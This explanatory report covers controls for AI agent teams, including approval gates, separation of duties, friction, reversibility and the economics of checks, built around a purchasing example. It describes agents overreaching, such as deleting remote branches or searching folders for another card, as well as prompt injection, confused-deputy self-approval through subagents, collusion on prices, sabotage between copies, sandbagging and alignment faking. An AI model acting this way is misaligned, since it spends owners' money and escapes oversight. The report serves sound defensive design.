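# Organising AI agents like a company: approval gates, spending checks, budgets and friction for irreversible actions

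## What AI agents and agent teams are, and what can go wrong when they act

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, and the software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action. Companies use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers, and some agents can also edit records, make payments and change a business's servers. When several agents share the work, their owner can organise them roughly as a company organises its staff. For example, one agent proposes a purchase, something else approves it, and another component holds the means of payment. Expensive or irreversible steps take longer than other steps.

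The case for such caution is that agents act. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) compares an agent's failures with a chatbot's. When a chatbot gets a fact wrong, the reader can notice and discard the sentence, but an agent that makes the same mistake may delete a record or trigger a payment, which a later correction in text does not undo. An agent's steps also build on one another, so everything after step two may depend on a guess made there. When an agent proceeds without information it needs, it usually leaves no record that the information was missing, so nobody gets a chance to object.

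### The loop, the tools and the harness

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Stripped of engineering detail, it runs like this:

1. The software assembles a prompt: standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns text.
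3. If that text asks for a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the output to the prompt.
4. It sends the longer prompt to the model and repeats, until the model returns an ordinary message instead of a tool request. Control then goes back to the user.

A tool is any function that the software offers to the model, such as reading a file, searching the web, sending an email or placing an order. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), tools turn a static language model into something that can act in the world. But the model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions such as deleting a file or paying an invoice. The harness can therefore also block an action, delay it or hold it for a person's approval, and most of the controls borrowed from companies are built into it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report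 by Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use "harness" only for the software that runs the loop and call the added tools and memory the "scaffold". The distinction rarely matters for questions of control, so "harness" can cover both.

An agent's actions have to be checked one by one as it works, because its owner cannot read through them beforehand as an engineer can read a script. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the model decides at each step what to do next, that two runs of the same task can take different paths, and that what a step means depends on the steps before it. For example, emailing a supplier is harmless unless the agent has just opened the payroll file. One request can also lead to hundreds of tool calls.

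### A team that buys laptops

Reid and colleagues define a multi-agent system as two or more agents that can affect what each other does or knows. They call the connection between agents a link, which may be a message, a call from one program to another or just a shared folder. An agent team is a multi-agent system in which several agents with different roles work for one organisation towards a common goal.

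Suppose a small firm runs its purchasing with such a team. The human owner asks for new laptops for the staff. A buyer agent reads the staff list, compares suppliers and chooses 40 machines at $1,200 each, $48,000 in all. The buyer cannot pay, so it sends a request to an approver, which may be a person, a model or a fixed rule. The approver permits the request, refuses it or escalates it (passes the decision up to the owner). If the request is approved, an executor places the order. Only the executor holds the firm's payment details, and it uses them only for approved requests. An audit log records the request, the decision and the payment. This arrangement follows a rule that companies call separation of duties, under which no single party may both propose and approve a sensitive action. The point where the request waits for a decision is called an approval gate.

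Some commercial products already include parts of this arrangement. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a separate reviewer agent that can take the user's place when Codex requests permission to go beyond its limits. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a model decides whether an action may proceed. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reported that this mode would become the default for new sessions on most plans from 14 August 2026.

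Agents pass work to each other in a few standard ways. OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes a handoff, where control moves to a specialist agent, from an arrangement in which a manager agent calls specialists as tools and stays responsible for the answer. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes subagents, which do a side task and return a summary to the session that started them, and agent teams, an experimental feature in which a lead assigns the work and teammates message one another directly. In both Anthropic arrangements the workers are Claude sessions, so a buyer and an approver may be two instances of one model, each with its own instructions and running record of the task.

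Details can get lost when one agent hands work to another. Reid and colleagues imagine a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot forwards an accurate note that omits the departure airport and class of travel. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions, and the contractor gets a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Reid and colleagues propose a structured handoff, which replaces free text with a form that has fixed fields. For the laptops, the fields might be quantity, unit price, supplier, budget line and the requester's name, and an empty field would stop the request.

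The other is authority. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a subagent receives instructions from the agent above it in the place where a user's message normally goes, so any task looks fully authorised. Security engineers have long called the resulting failure the confused deputy, in which an agent that lacks a permission gets an agent that has it to act on its behalf. In the laptop firm, the executor is the obvious deputy. It should look for the approver's recorded decision and ignore any message from the buyer saying that the approver has agreed.

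The firm's rules also apply only to its own agents. Reid and colleagues use the term "singular governance" for a system in which one organisation controls every agent, and they warn that owners can wrongly place a system in that category. If the laptop supplier uses a sales agent to answer enquiries, the buyer is dealing with an agent that the firm did not configure and cannot shut down.

### Four sources of harm

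In the same engineering post, Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. Any of them could explain the request for 40 laptops.

An agent makes an honest error when it has its facts wrong. For example, the staff list might count one department twice when the firm needs only 28 machines, or the buyer might mistake the supplier's ordering function for a way to get a quote. In Anthropic's examples, a model misjudges how far its actions reach, such as by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. Long tasks can also lead to errors because a model can take in only so much text at once. The Codex harness therefore replaces a long history with a shorter version, which could leave out a price ceiling that the owner mentioned at the start.

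An agent overreaches when it understands the goal but goes further towards it than the owner would allow. For example, the owner asks what new laptops would cost, and the buyer orders them. Or a payment fails, and the buyer searches the shared folders for another card. In a case Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Overreach is hard to catch because it looks like competent problem-solving.

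The two differ in whether the agent lacks a fact or a permission. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian draw a similar distinction when they list the conditions under which an agent should pause. "Give Sarah a bonus" leaves out which Sarah, how much and why, so the agent should ask for exactly those items. If an order for $48,000 is complete and well-formed but nobody has approved it, the agent should state the consequences and request explicit approval of that step. Their third condition is that the agent cannot confirm the state of the world, for example whether an earlier order went through. The agent should then make one limited check, to avoid buying the laptops twice, and hand the matter over if doubt remains.

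In prompt injection, an outsider plants text in a web page, file or message that the agent will read, and the agent follows it as though it came from the owner. This is possible because the agent's loop adds the output of every tool to the same prompt as the owner's request. Codex labels each part of the prompt with a role that indicates how much weight it should carry, but these labels only guide the model and can't stop it from following planted text. The buyer reads supplier pages all day, and one of them could contain text that steers it to a particular seller or a different bank account.

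The last source is a model whose goals conflict with its owner's. Reid and colleagues note that words like "goal", when applied to agents, describe patterns of behaviour and their effects, and don't imply human-like understanding or intent. Training might leave a model with a goal in this sense, a tendency that serves some end other than the firm's. The buyer might then order 40 machines where 28 would do, because spare computers are useful for that end, and attach a sensible-looking justification.

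Anthropic observes that blocking the action is the defence in all four cases, so an approver can refuse a bad order without diagnosing it. But if the approver questions the agent, the usefulness of the answer depends on the cause. If the agent made an honest error, asking "why 40?" may well reveal that one department appears twice. After a prompt injection, the agent may give a coherent answer that repeats the planted text. If the agent's goals conflict with the company's, its answer may be deceptive.

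### Friction, and three things it is not

Friction is any delay, cost or extra step that someone deliberately adds before an action without blocking it. The idea comes from designing software for people, where the usual aim is to remove effort. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) argued that some effort is worth keeping because a deliberate delay can make people reflect. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) treats friction as a resource for designers, and its examples include prompts to think about accuracy before sharing a news story. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) summarises the usual explanation for why this works, which is that a small slowdown interrupts an automatic response and leaves time for deliberate reasoning.

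That account fits a person at an approval gate but fits an agent badly. A form with twenty fields discourages a tired employee, but an agent completes it in seconds. A day's wait gives an employee time for second thoughts, but the buyer's model need not run during that day and may resume with the same prompt it had before. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Levels of Friction*, makes the wider point that AI removes frictions on which institutions had implicitly relied. For example, tedium used to limit how many job applications and lawsuits people filed. Friction for agents therefore has to work through something other than tedium. A pause can give another party time to look, an extra step can require a fact or permission that the agent does not have, and a charge can draw down a limited budget.

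Mowshowitz also describes a scale that runs from things that happen by default, to things that are available but annoying, to things that are illegal, and finally to things that are physically impossible. Friction belongs at the annoying level. He argues that relative friction is often what matters, so a destructive option should be harder to take than its constructive alternative. In the laptop firm, a $40 keyboard might go straight through while the $48,000 order waits.

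A prohibition rules out an action entirely. For example, a firm might forbid any single order above $10,000, whoever asks for it. This gives certainty, but it also prevents the firm from making the laptop purchase in one order even when the purchase is sensible. A prohibition written in the agent's instructions works only if the model follows it, whereas a check in the harness or the executor holds even if the model misreads or disregards its instructions. Codex lets users set rules that allow a particular command, stop to ask first, or forbid it.

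A sandbox limits what software can reach, for example by confining it to one project folder with no network access. OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation distinguishes this from approval: the sandbox sets technical boundaries within which the agent can work without interruption, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing them. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers the command tool that Codex itself provides, but tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits. A sandbox also doesn't check whether a permitted action is sensible, so it wouldn't stop a purchasing agent with access to an approved supplier from ordering 400 laptops instead of 40.

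Monitoring after the fact means letting the agent act and checking the record later. It doesn't slow the agent down, and it is enough when a mistake can still be undone, for example by cancelling a laptop order before it ships. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) questions whether emergency shutdowns and rollbacks will always work, because agents can act faster than people can follow and some actions can't be undone.

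Reid and colleagues have general terms for these differences. A prevention control, such as the approver, acts before the failure. A recovery control, such as a cancellation window, detects a failure under way and limits the damage. A foundational control, such as the audit log, is one the others depend on. An example of an assurance activity is a test in which the owner slips a bad request into the queue to see whether the approver catches it.

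Set against the four sources of harm, the devices compare as follows.

| Source of harm | Friction | Prohibition | Sandbox | Monitoring afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Gives somebody time to notice the wrong quantity | Stops only the errors that somebody foresaw | Confines the damage to what the agent can reach | Enough if the order is still cancellable |
| Overreach | Exposes the missing permission before the money moves | Stops whatever the owner ruled out in advance | Keeps stray cards and passwords out of reach | Reveals the habit, after the first purchase |
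| Prompt injection | Helps if the approver judges independently of the planted text | Holds if software enforces it | Blocks unknown destinations, but not a permitted supplier's page | May come after the money has gone |
| Conflicting goals | Helps if the pause brings in a separate judgement | Holds until the agent finds a permitted route to the same end | Limits the means available | Weak if the agent's actions look routine |

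A delay alone does not protect against prompt injection or conflicting goals, because the agent can send the same request an hour later with the same planted text in its prompt or the same goal. Whether the delay helps depends on who or what reviews the request in the meantime, and on whether that reviewer has read the same planted text or shares the agent's goal.

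## Why companies divide decisions, and which of the reasons hold for AI agents

Companies usually guard against unchecked spending by separating duties, and economists have explained in some detail why this helps. Some of their reasons concern information and apply fairly well to AI agents. Others depend on careers, money and the fear of dismissal, and are much harder to apply to agents.

### The four steps of a decision

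The standard account comes from Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*. In a large corporation the managers who take the important decisions often own little of the company, so the shareholders bear most of the loss when a decision goes wrong. Fama and Jensen wanted to explain how such organisations survive. They divide a decision into four steps:

1. Initiation: someone proposes a use of the organisation's resources.
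2. Ratification: someone chooses which proposals go ahead.
3. Implementation: someone carries out the chosen proposals.
4. Monitoring: someone measures how the decision-makers performed and rewards them accordingly.

The same person usually initiates and implements a decision, since both steps require detailed knowledge of the job. Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". They hypothesise that organisations separate control from management wherever the managers do not bear a major share of the losses. A manager who could ratify their own proposals could steer money towards themselves, and if they also monitored the results, they could report a success. This separation applies to each decision individually, so a person may manage some decisions and control others.

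Fama and Jensen support this by comparing large corporations, professional partnerships, mutual funds, insurers and nonprofits. All have some kind of board that ratifies and monitors the top managers' decisions. The comparison is evidence that separation is common among organisations that survive, but it doesn't measure how many bad decisions separation stops.

In the laptop firm, the buyer initiates, the approver ratifies and the executor implements. Monitoring comes later, when somebody compares the delivery with the staff list, finds 12 machines that nobody needs, traces them to the department that the list counted twice, and changes what the buyer may do next time. The audit log makes this possible, but only if somebody reads it.

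The agent team differs from Fama and Jensen's company in two ways. First, it takes implementation away from the buyer, because a buyer that held the payment details could pay before anyone ratified the order. Second, monitoring in a company leads to pay, promotion or dismissal, which have no obvious counterpart for an agent.

Fama and Jensen exempt small owner-run businesses from dividing decisions. When one or two people have all the relevant knowledge, it is cheaper to let them decide and bear the losses themselves, as a shopkeeper does after buying too many laptops. But the exemption depends on the decision-maker bearing the loss, and the buyer agent bears none of the $14,400 spent on surplus machines. An agent team is more like a small nonprofit, where Fama and Jensen expect decisions to be divided even if one person knows everything relevant. By that reasoning, an agent team of any size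 needs to divide its decisions. The approver agent doesn't bear the loss either, so final responsibility has to rest with a person who does.

### Separation of duties in accounting and computing

Fama and Jensen illustrate their principle with a bookkeeping rule. Auditors recommend that whoever sends out a company's bills have no role in receiving or recording payments, because someone with both jobs could keep a payment and alter the records to match.

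Computer scientists adopted the idea in the 1970s. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed "separation of privilege" among eight principles for designing secure systems, and credited Roger Needham with pointing out its relevance to computing in 1973. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people or programs can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder's examples are safe-deposit boxes and the launch of nuclear weapons.

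Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles matter just as much for agents. Least privilege means giving each program only the powers its job requires, which is why the buyer has no payment details. Complete mediation means checking every access, which they note requires a foolproof way to identify who made each request.

Much early work on computer security concerned military secrets. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson argued that businesses care more about keeping their records correct and preventing fraud, and they made separation of duty central to their model. Their paper prompted a workshop that October on modelling information integrity, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Later, Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, described a widely used product for financial transactions that enforced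 separation of duty dynamically. Under a dynamic rule, a clerk may propose one payment and approve a colleague's, but may never approve their own. This suits agents well, since the same model may act as buyer at one time and approver at another.

Researchers also organised software agents along human lines well before language models. In the Contract Net Protocol of 1980, one agent announces a task, others bid for it, and the announcer picks a winner (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026). In 2004 Jacques Ferber and colleagues proposed describing a system by its groups and roles instead of the inner workings of each agent, and Bryan Horling and Victor Lesser surveyed structures such as hierarchies, teams and markets. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev and colleagues argue that this tradition helps agents solve problems together but lacks ways to enforce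 accountability. In 2023 two research systems, MetaGPT and ChatDev, gave language models the job titles of a software company to produce better software.

### The argument from companies to agents

The case for running an agent team like a company rests on four premises:

1. The proposer and the approver fail differently, so the approver notices what the proposer missed.
2. The approver has information and incentives of its own.
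3. Penalties deter both of them from abusing their roles.
4. Nobody can approve their own request by acting through somebody else.

If all four conditions hold, few harmful requests should get through. Human staff only partly meet them, so the useful comparison is between ordinary employees and a team made of copies of one model.

An approver prevents more bad purchases when it makes different mistakes from the buyer. Suppose the buyer sends a bad order once in 20 requests, and the approver misses one bad order in ten. If their errors are unrelated, one request in 200 ends in a bad purchase. If the approver tends to be wrong about the same orders as the buyer, and misses eight in ten of the bad ones, the rate rises to one in 25.

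Employees differ in training, experience and recent reading, although people in one office can overlook the same things. Copies of a model differ much less. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents as "low variance", meaning they often act alike where people would act in many different ways. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents starting at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program.

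Those are similar choices, which is not quite the same as similar mistakes in approving requests. Anthropic also expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different contexts. The owner can make use of that difference. If the buyer miscounted the staff, a fresh copy of the model that reads the original list may count correctly, but it will probably repeat any error the model has learned about how suppliers quote prices. Using a different model for the approver may help, depending on how much the two models' errors overlap.

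**Information and incentives.** A finance officer knows what is left in the budget and gets the blame when it runs out. Fama and Jensen add that colleagues learn things about one another that their superiors can't easily see, and have career reasons to use that knowledge.

An owner can give an approver agent its own information, such as the budget, past orders and the original staff list, but agents may not make good use of separate information. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options. The facts that everyone knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. Human groups have the same weakness. The result suggests that an approver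 should consult its own sources and reach a provisional answer before it reads the buyer's arguments.

The closest thing an agent has to an incentive is an instruction, such as "protect the budget". Such instructions may work better than expected among copies of the same model. In another experiment, Anthropic told three instances of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them and began sabotaging each other's work, though many runs ended in a truce, including 98% of those with Mythos 5. So copies with conflicting instructions can oppose each other fiercely, and an approver won't necessarily side with the buyer just because they share a model. The experiment does not show that the approver will be careful or stay within its role.

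**Penalties.** *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) describes a disagreement among economists about which penalties best restrain managers. Berle and Means in 1932 saw managers enriching themselves as the central problem and looked mainly to the law, while Jensen and Meckling in 1976 emphasised private arrangements such as financial incentives. Both approaches need the manager to have something to lose. Fama and Jensen use the same reasoning to explain why outside directors (board members from outside the company) are diligent. They may be paid little directly, but their reputation as experts in controlling decisions suffers if the company's controls break down.

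As Anthropic puts it, agents have "no reputation to lose". An owner can prevent a repeat by shutting down a bad buyer or reducing its permissions, but the prospect of this probably wouldn't restrain the buyer beforehand. Tomašev and colleagues propose substitutes. An agent could post a deposit before starting a task and forfeit it if the work proved faulty, and its past performance record could determine how much authority it gets. A deposit could work between companies, because the agent's owner would lose money and so have a reason to supply a better agent. Inside the laptop firm, a forfeited deposit would only move the firm's own money from one account to another.

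This is the premise that fails most clearly for copies of one model. The failure is partly offset by the absence of some temptations, since an agent has no use for a kickback or a company car. Tomašev and colleagues think most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they cite controlled experiments in which models deliberately underperformed in tests or pretended to share their trainers' aims. They also point out that a model can learn to exploit a badly specified goal without wanting anything for itself.

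In a company, a manager can evade a second-signature rule by pressuring a subordinate to sign. Fama and Jensen expect boards to protect senior managers from reprisals by other senior managers, so that bad news still reaches the board.

Software can be stricter than this, because nobody can embarrass or threaten an executor into accepting anything but the approver's recorded decision. The weak point is that agents can create other agents. A buyer that can start a subagent could tell it to approve the laptops, and the log would show two names although one agent wrote both sets of instructions. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a delegating agent should pass on only the part of its own authority that the task requires, with further rules about which permissions it may grant at all. A buyer that cannot approve purchases could not then create an approver. If the harness enforces such rules,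 this premise holds more firmly for agents than for people.

### The case for borrowing from companies

The best arguments for the analogy between companies and AI agents do not depend on agents having human motives. Tomašev and colleagues take several ideas about delegation itself from research on human organisations.

One reason companies divide decisions is the span of control, the number of workers a manager can supervise effectively. An owner who receives requests from many AI agents has the same problem. The number of agents one person can oversee before fatigue and errors become unacceptable depends on the work, because routine purchases need less attention per request than sensitive ones.

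An authority gradient is a difference in rank or ability large enough to hinder communication. The term comes from aviation, and researchers have since studied the effect in medicine, where junior staff may not question a senior colleague's mistake. Tomašev and colleagues expect models to behave similarly because they tend to follow instructions and to please whoever gives them. Telling the approver that the buyer is the firm's head of purchasing would therefore be unwise. The gradient can also lead the more capable party to overestimate what the other knows and leave out necessary details.

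The zone of indifference is the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking them over. For a current model, this covers roughly everything that its safety training and instructions do not forbid. If the owner asks for laptops for "the staff" and the buyer includes contractors who already have their own, the approver may accept the request because it is within budget, and the executor may place the order because it was approved. Nobody has broken a rule. In longer chains of agents, small misunderstandings like this can spread further. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to have "dynamic cognitive friction", the ability to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to question or refer to a person.

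They also propose "liability firebreaks". At set points in a long chain, an agent must either take on full liability for everything further down or stop and ask a person for fresh authority. Within one firm, only the second option means much, because an agent cannot pay for the damage. They would skip such checks below a certain level of risk and complexity, where they argue that the overhead of careful delegation exceeds the value of the task. The $40 keyboard would fall below that level.

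These are proposals, and the research behind them is largely about people. But the problems the proposals address would arise even if every agent were perfectly loyal, which makes it more plausible that company-style remedies would help.

Drexler argues in *The Open Agency Model* that for large, consequential tasks, an organisation of AI systems is safer than one opaque agent that both plans and acts. In his proposal, several models produce competing plans, other models help people compare them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps with a schedule and a budget. Because one component has to carry out another's plan, the plan must be written down. People can then read it too, and they have good reason to reject it if it is badly explained.

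Few firms would pay three employees to prepare the same purchase, but running three buyer agents is cheap. If two agents ask for 28 laptops and the third asks for 40, the discrepancy is visible before anyone has to judge whether 40 is reasonable.

Drexler stresses that he is describing roles, and that large, highly capable models could fill any or all of them. But he also asks for diversity among the planners, the critics and the agents that act. In a separate online discussion, he argued that deliberate diversity can almost guarantee that AI systems fail to collude. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it gives little reassurance about a team of identical copies. A reader of the original post warned that even if each agent is mostly well behaved, the system as a whole may come under pressure to pursue something else, such as a larger budget.

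### When a second approver does not help

Giving agents company roles does not by itself give them a company's discipline. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game, it told some groups to form specialised teams and gave others a chief executive who assigned the work. Neither arrangement made much difference, and the games were poor in every case. That experiment tested coordination, though, and the evidence about wrongdoing comes from laboratory studies of people.

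Many organisations recommend protecting against corruption with the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to conduct a piece of business. Schickora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it with 192 participants in a bribery game. A client could offer an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted the bribe could then do the client a favour or keep the money and do nothing. The favour gained the client 16 units, cost the official 4 and cost the public 24. The public's losses fell on other participants or, in some sessions, reduced a donation to Doctors without Borders. Participants played ten rounds with the same partners.

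In some versions, two officials had to decide together. Each first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they had not agreed by then, the honest option won automatically, so either official could veto the corrupt deal.

With one official, 25% of possible corrupt deals succeeded. With two officials, 47% succeeded when each received the full bribe and 42% when they had to split it. If two officials had decided independently, each agreeing 25% of the time, both would have agreed in only about 6% of cases. Schickora attributes the rise to discussion. Pairs were better than individuals at working out that exchanging favours would be profitable over ten rounds, and arguments about profit displaced arguments about the harm to others.

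*Do two bribe less than one* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) later tested the four-eyes principle on the people offering bribes rather than those receiving them. Adding a second person had no effect when the game was played once, but reduced bribes when it was repeated. The effect of a second person therefore seems to depend on who that person is and how often the parties meet.

Unlike an approver agent, Schickora's officials personally earned money by agreeing, so the study is limited evidence about a reviewer who gains nothing from the purchase. But an owner could accidentally recreate the problem, for example by instructing both buyer and approver to keep orders moving. In the study, shared goals and a chance to talk were enough to undermine a formal veto, even though the officials, unlike agents built on the same model, were not copies of each other.

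Preventing private conversation may not be enough to stop agents from colluding. Anthropic had between three and eight agents compete as sellers, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they still used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Buyers and approvers are not rival sellers, but the result suggests that agents with compatible interests can coordinate through any information they can both see.

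The most direct evidence about agent teams comes from Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They compared single agents with teams running the same model on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethical ones. Ten were consulting projects based on enforcement actions by US federal agencies, and two were software projects. On average, the teams achieved the business goals better but followed their developer's standards of behaviour less closely.

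In the main comparison, which used Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale. Some of the gap was due to single agents refusing more often, but 2.27 points remained after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals. A language model scored the proposals, and people who rated 74 of them without knowing which system had produced them found the same gap. Opus 4.1 is no longer a recent model, and Shen and colleagues do not claim that every model behaves this way.

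The software teams in Shen and colleagues' study already had a form of peer review, in which one coding agent had to ask another to approve its work. The simple review measures that the researchers tested did not close the gap. They put much of the problem down to the division of labour, because agents working on a narrow piece of a task lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole. An approver that sees only a complete and well-formed request for 40 laptops has a similarly narrow view, and would have to look at the staff list itself to catch the double-counted department.

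The other finding is that an agent's refusal changed nothing in the consulting teams, because the team did not need that agent's consent. When an agent declined to take part, the others stopped emailing it and finished the proposal without it. In the laptop firm, the approver's refusal stops the order, as long as the buyer cannot look for a more agreeable approver.

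## Reversibility: deciding which actions should be slowed down

If every action in the laptop firm needed approval, the buyer could not open a supplier's web page without permission. Most of what agents do needs no such check. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classified 536 tools that agents can call and judged that 62% of them change nothing. Among the rest, friction most obviously belongs before actions that nobody can undo. Tomašev and colleagues likewise list reversibility as one of the properties that should determine how to delegate a task.

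### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if somebody can restore the earlier state exactly. It is compensable if a further action can offset its effect without erasing it, and irreversible if neither is possible at an acceptable cost in the time available. The buyer can reverse a change to a spreadsheet by restoring the saved version. The firm can compensate for a mistaken order by returning the laptops and paying a fee. It cannot recover a payment to a fraudster who has already emptied the account.

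The definition should include time and cost because an action's class can change. In the first hour, the firm may be able to cancel the laptop order free of charge. After delivery, returning the 12 surplus machines might cost 15% of their $14,400 price, or $2,160. Once the return period ends, the firm can only resell them at a loss, and whether that still counts as compensation depends on how large a loss it will accept.

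Managers may know the distinction as one-way and two-way doors, from Jeff Bezos's letters to Amazon's shareholders. *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (Los Angeles Times, 2016) reports that he called consequential decisions that are irreversible or nearly so "Type 1", and warned large companies against making every decision in the same way. Farnam Street's *Unconventional and Determined* (2024) reprints a passage in which he adds that most decisions are reversible, or Type 2, and that a small group with good judgement should make them quickly. He repeated the advice in the next year's letter, Amazon's *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?* Bezos was worried about slowness, so he saw the distinction as a reason to remove friction as well as to add it.

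*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) applied compensation to long database transactions that delayed other users by holding on to parts of a database. It proposed splitting each long transaction into a sequence of short ones. The database system guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or "compensating transactions" amend the partial result. For the laptops, the sequence might reserve the money, enter the machines in the asset register and place the order. If the supplier has no stock, compensating transactions delete the entries and release the money. But another agent may have seen the reduced budget in the meantime and turned down a request for chairs, and releasing the money does not reopen that request.

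Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

1. Somebody has recorded the earlier state in full.
2. Whoever is acting already has the power to write that state back, without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

One proposed scale sorts actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover, and irreversible. "Hard to recover" covers actions that need a person or an unpredictable amount of effort to undo, as well as any change to access rights. Under the suggested policy, an agent can make restorable changes and report them afterwards, but must ask before making compensable ones unless they fit a budget approved in advance. An agent should never take an irreversible action on its own authority.

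### Hard cases

Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent email. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, call it compensable, because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class deliberate delivery to an outsider as irreversible, even if somebody later deletes the message. Each view fits some emails. A correction can fix a wrong delivery date, but it can't undo the disclosure of an attached payroll file. The class depends on the contents and the recipient, so a harness can't classify an email by the tool's name alone. A cautious harness would therefore treat all outside email as irreversible, apart from a short list of safe cases.

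A backup doesn't help when data leaks, because the firm still has its own copy. The firm can change a leaked password, but not an employee's date of birth. A leak takes two steps, reading and sending, so once an agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software moves any action that could send data outside into the top class, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded attacks on agents and could identify the harmful step in 29 of them. Their rule would have stopped all 29, while a simple rule that stops every change to stored data would have stopped 18. The difference came entirely from treating visits to web pages as a possible way for data to leave.

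A firm with nightly backups can class the deletion of its database as reversible only if the backup would survive, which means keeping it where the agent's credentials give no access. Deleting an old backup breaks nothing at the time, because nobody is using the file, but it may make the next mistaken deletion irreversible. A harness should therefore check how an action affects the means of recovery as well as live data.

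The last case is a series of small steps, which can be slow to undo even if each one is reversible. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) tested agents on simulated business records, and in one run an agent reassigned 189 customer cases that had nothing to do with its task. The damage was rated low on Khurdi's scale, which is based only on the worst single step, because reassigning a case is reversible. If putting one case back takes a minute, putting back 189 takes over three hours, assuming somebody recorded who had each one. By then staff may have worked on the wrong cases. A harness that sorts actions one at a time also needs a counter that makes the agent stop and ask after, say, 20 changes of the same kind.

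Khurdi also points out that some actions are irreversible for reasons unrelated to data. If an agent makes a change without the required committee approval, anyone can reset the field in the database, but resetting it does not supply the missing approval.

### When a check pays for itself

Even an irreversible action may not be worth checking if it is nearly always right and the loss would be small. If a proposed action has probability q of being harmful, and a harmful action causes an expected loss of L when it goes ahead, then the expected loss per action without a check is q·L.

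A check costs c each time and catches a share d of the harmful actions, so harmful actions that slip through still cost q·(1 − d)·L on average. The check also wrongly blocks a share f of the good actions, each of which would have been worth B. The total with a check is therefore c + q·(1 − d)·L + (1 − q)·f·B. The check pays when this total is smaller than q·L, which simplifies to:

q·d·L > c + (1 − q)·f·B

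The left side is the loss that the check prevents, and the right side is what the check costs.

Suppose an agent submits a request to delete a database table. One in 500 such requests is harmful (q = 0.2%), and a harmful deletion costs $50,000. A check on each request costs $2 and catches 80% of the harmful ones, but it also blocks 5% of the good ones, at a loss of $40 each. Per request, the check prevents 0.002 × 0.8 × $50,000 = $80 of expected loss and costs $2 + 0.998 × 0.05 × $40, or about $4. It would still save money if only one request in 5,000 were harmful.

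Suppose the firm has a backup that works 95% of the time and costs $200 to restore, and that it loses the full $50,000 when the backup fails. The expected loss from a wrong deletion falls to 0.95 × $200 + 0.05 × $50,000 = $2,690, of which $2,500 comes from backup failures. The check now prevents about $4.30 in expected losses and still costs about $4, so it barely breaks even. With a backup that worked 99% of the time, the check would prevent only $1.12 and the firm should drop it. But if the backup sits on the same disk as the database and one command can delete both, the expected loss goes back to nearly $50,000. How much checking the firm needs therefore depends heavily on whether anyone has tested the backup.

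The calculation treats a 0.2% chance of losing $50,000 as equal to a certain loss of $100, which is wrong for a firm that would go bankrupt if it lost $50,000. It also treats q and d as fixed, but an attacker who plants instructions in a web page will look for harmful actions that the check tends to miss.

Good figures for d and f are also hard to find. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) ran an automatic check on 9,930 commands of the kind agents type to control a computer. The check caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of the valid ones. But these rates don't measure how well it catches harmful commands, since a valid command can still delete the wrong database.

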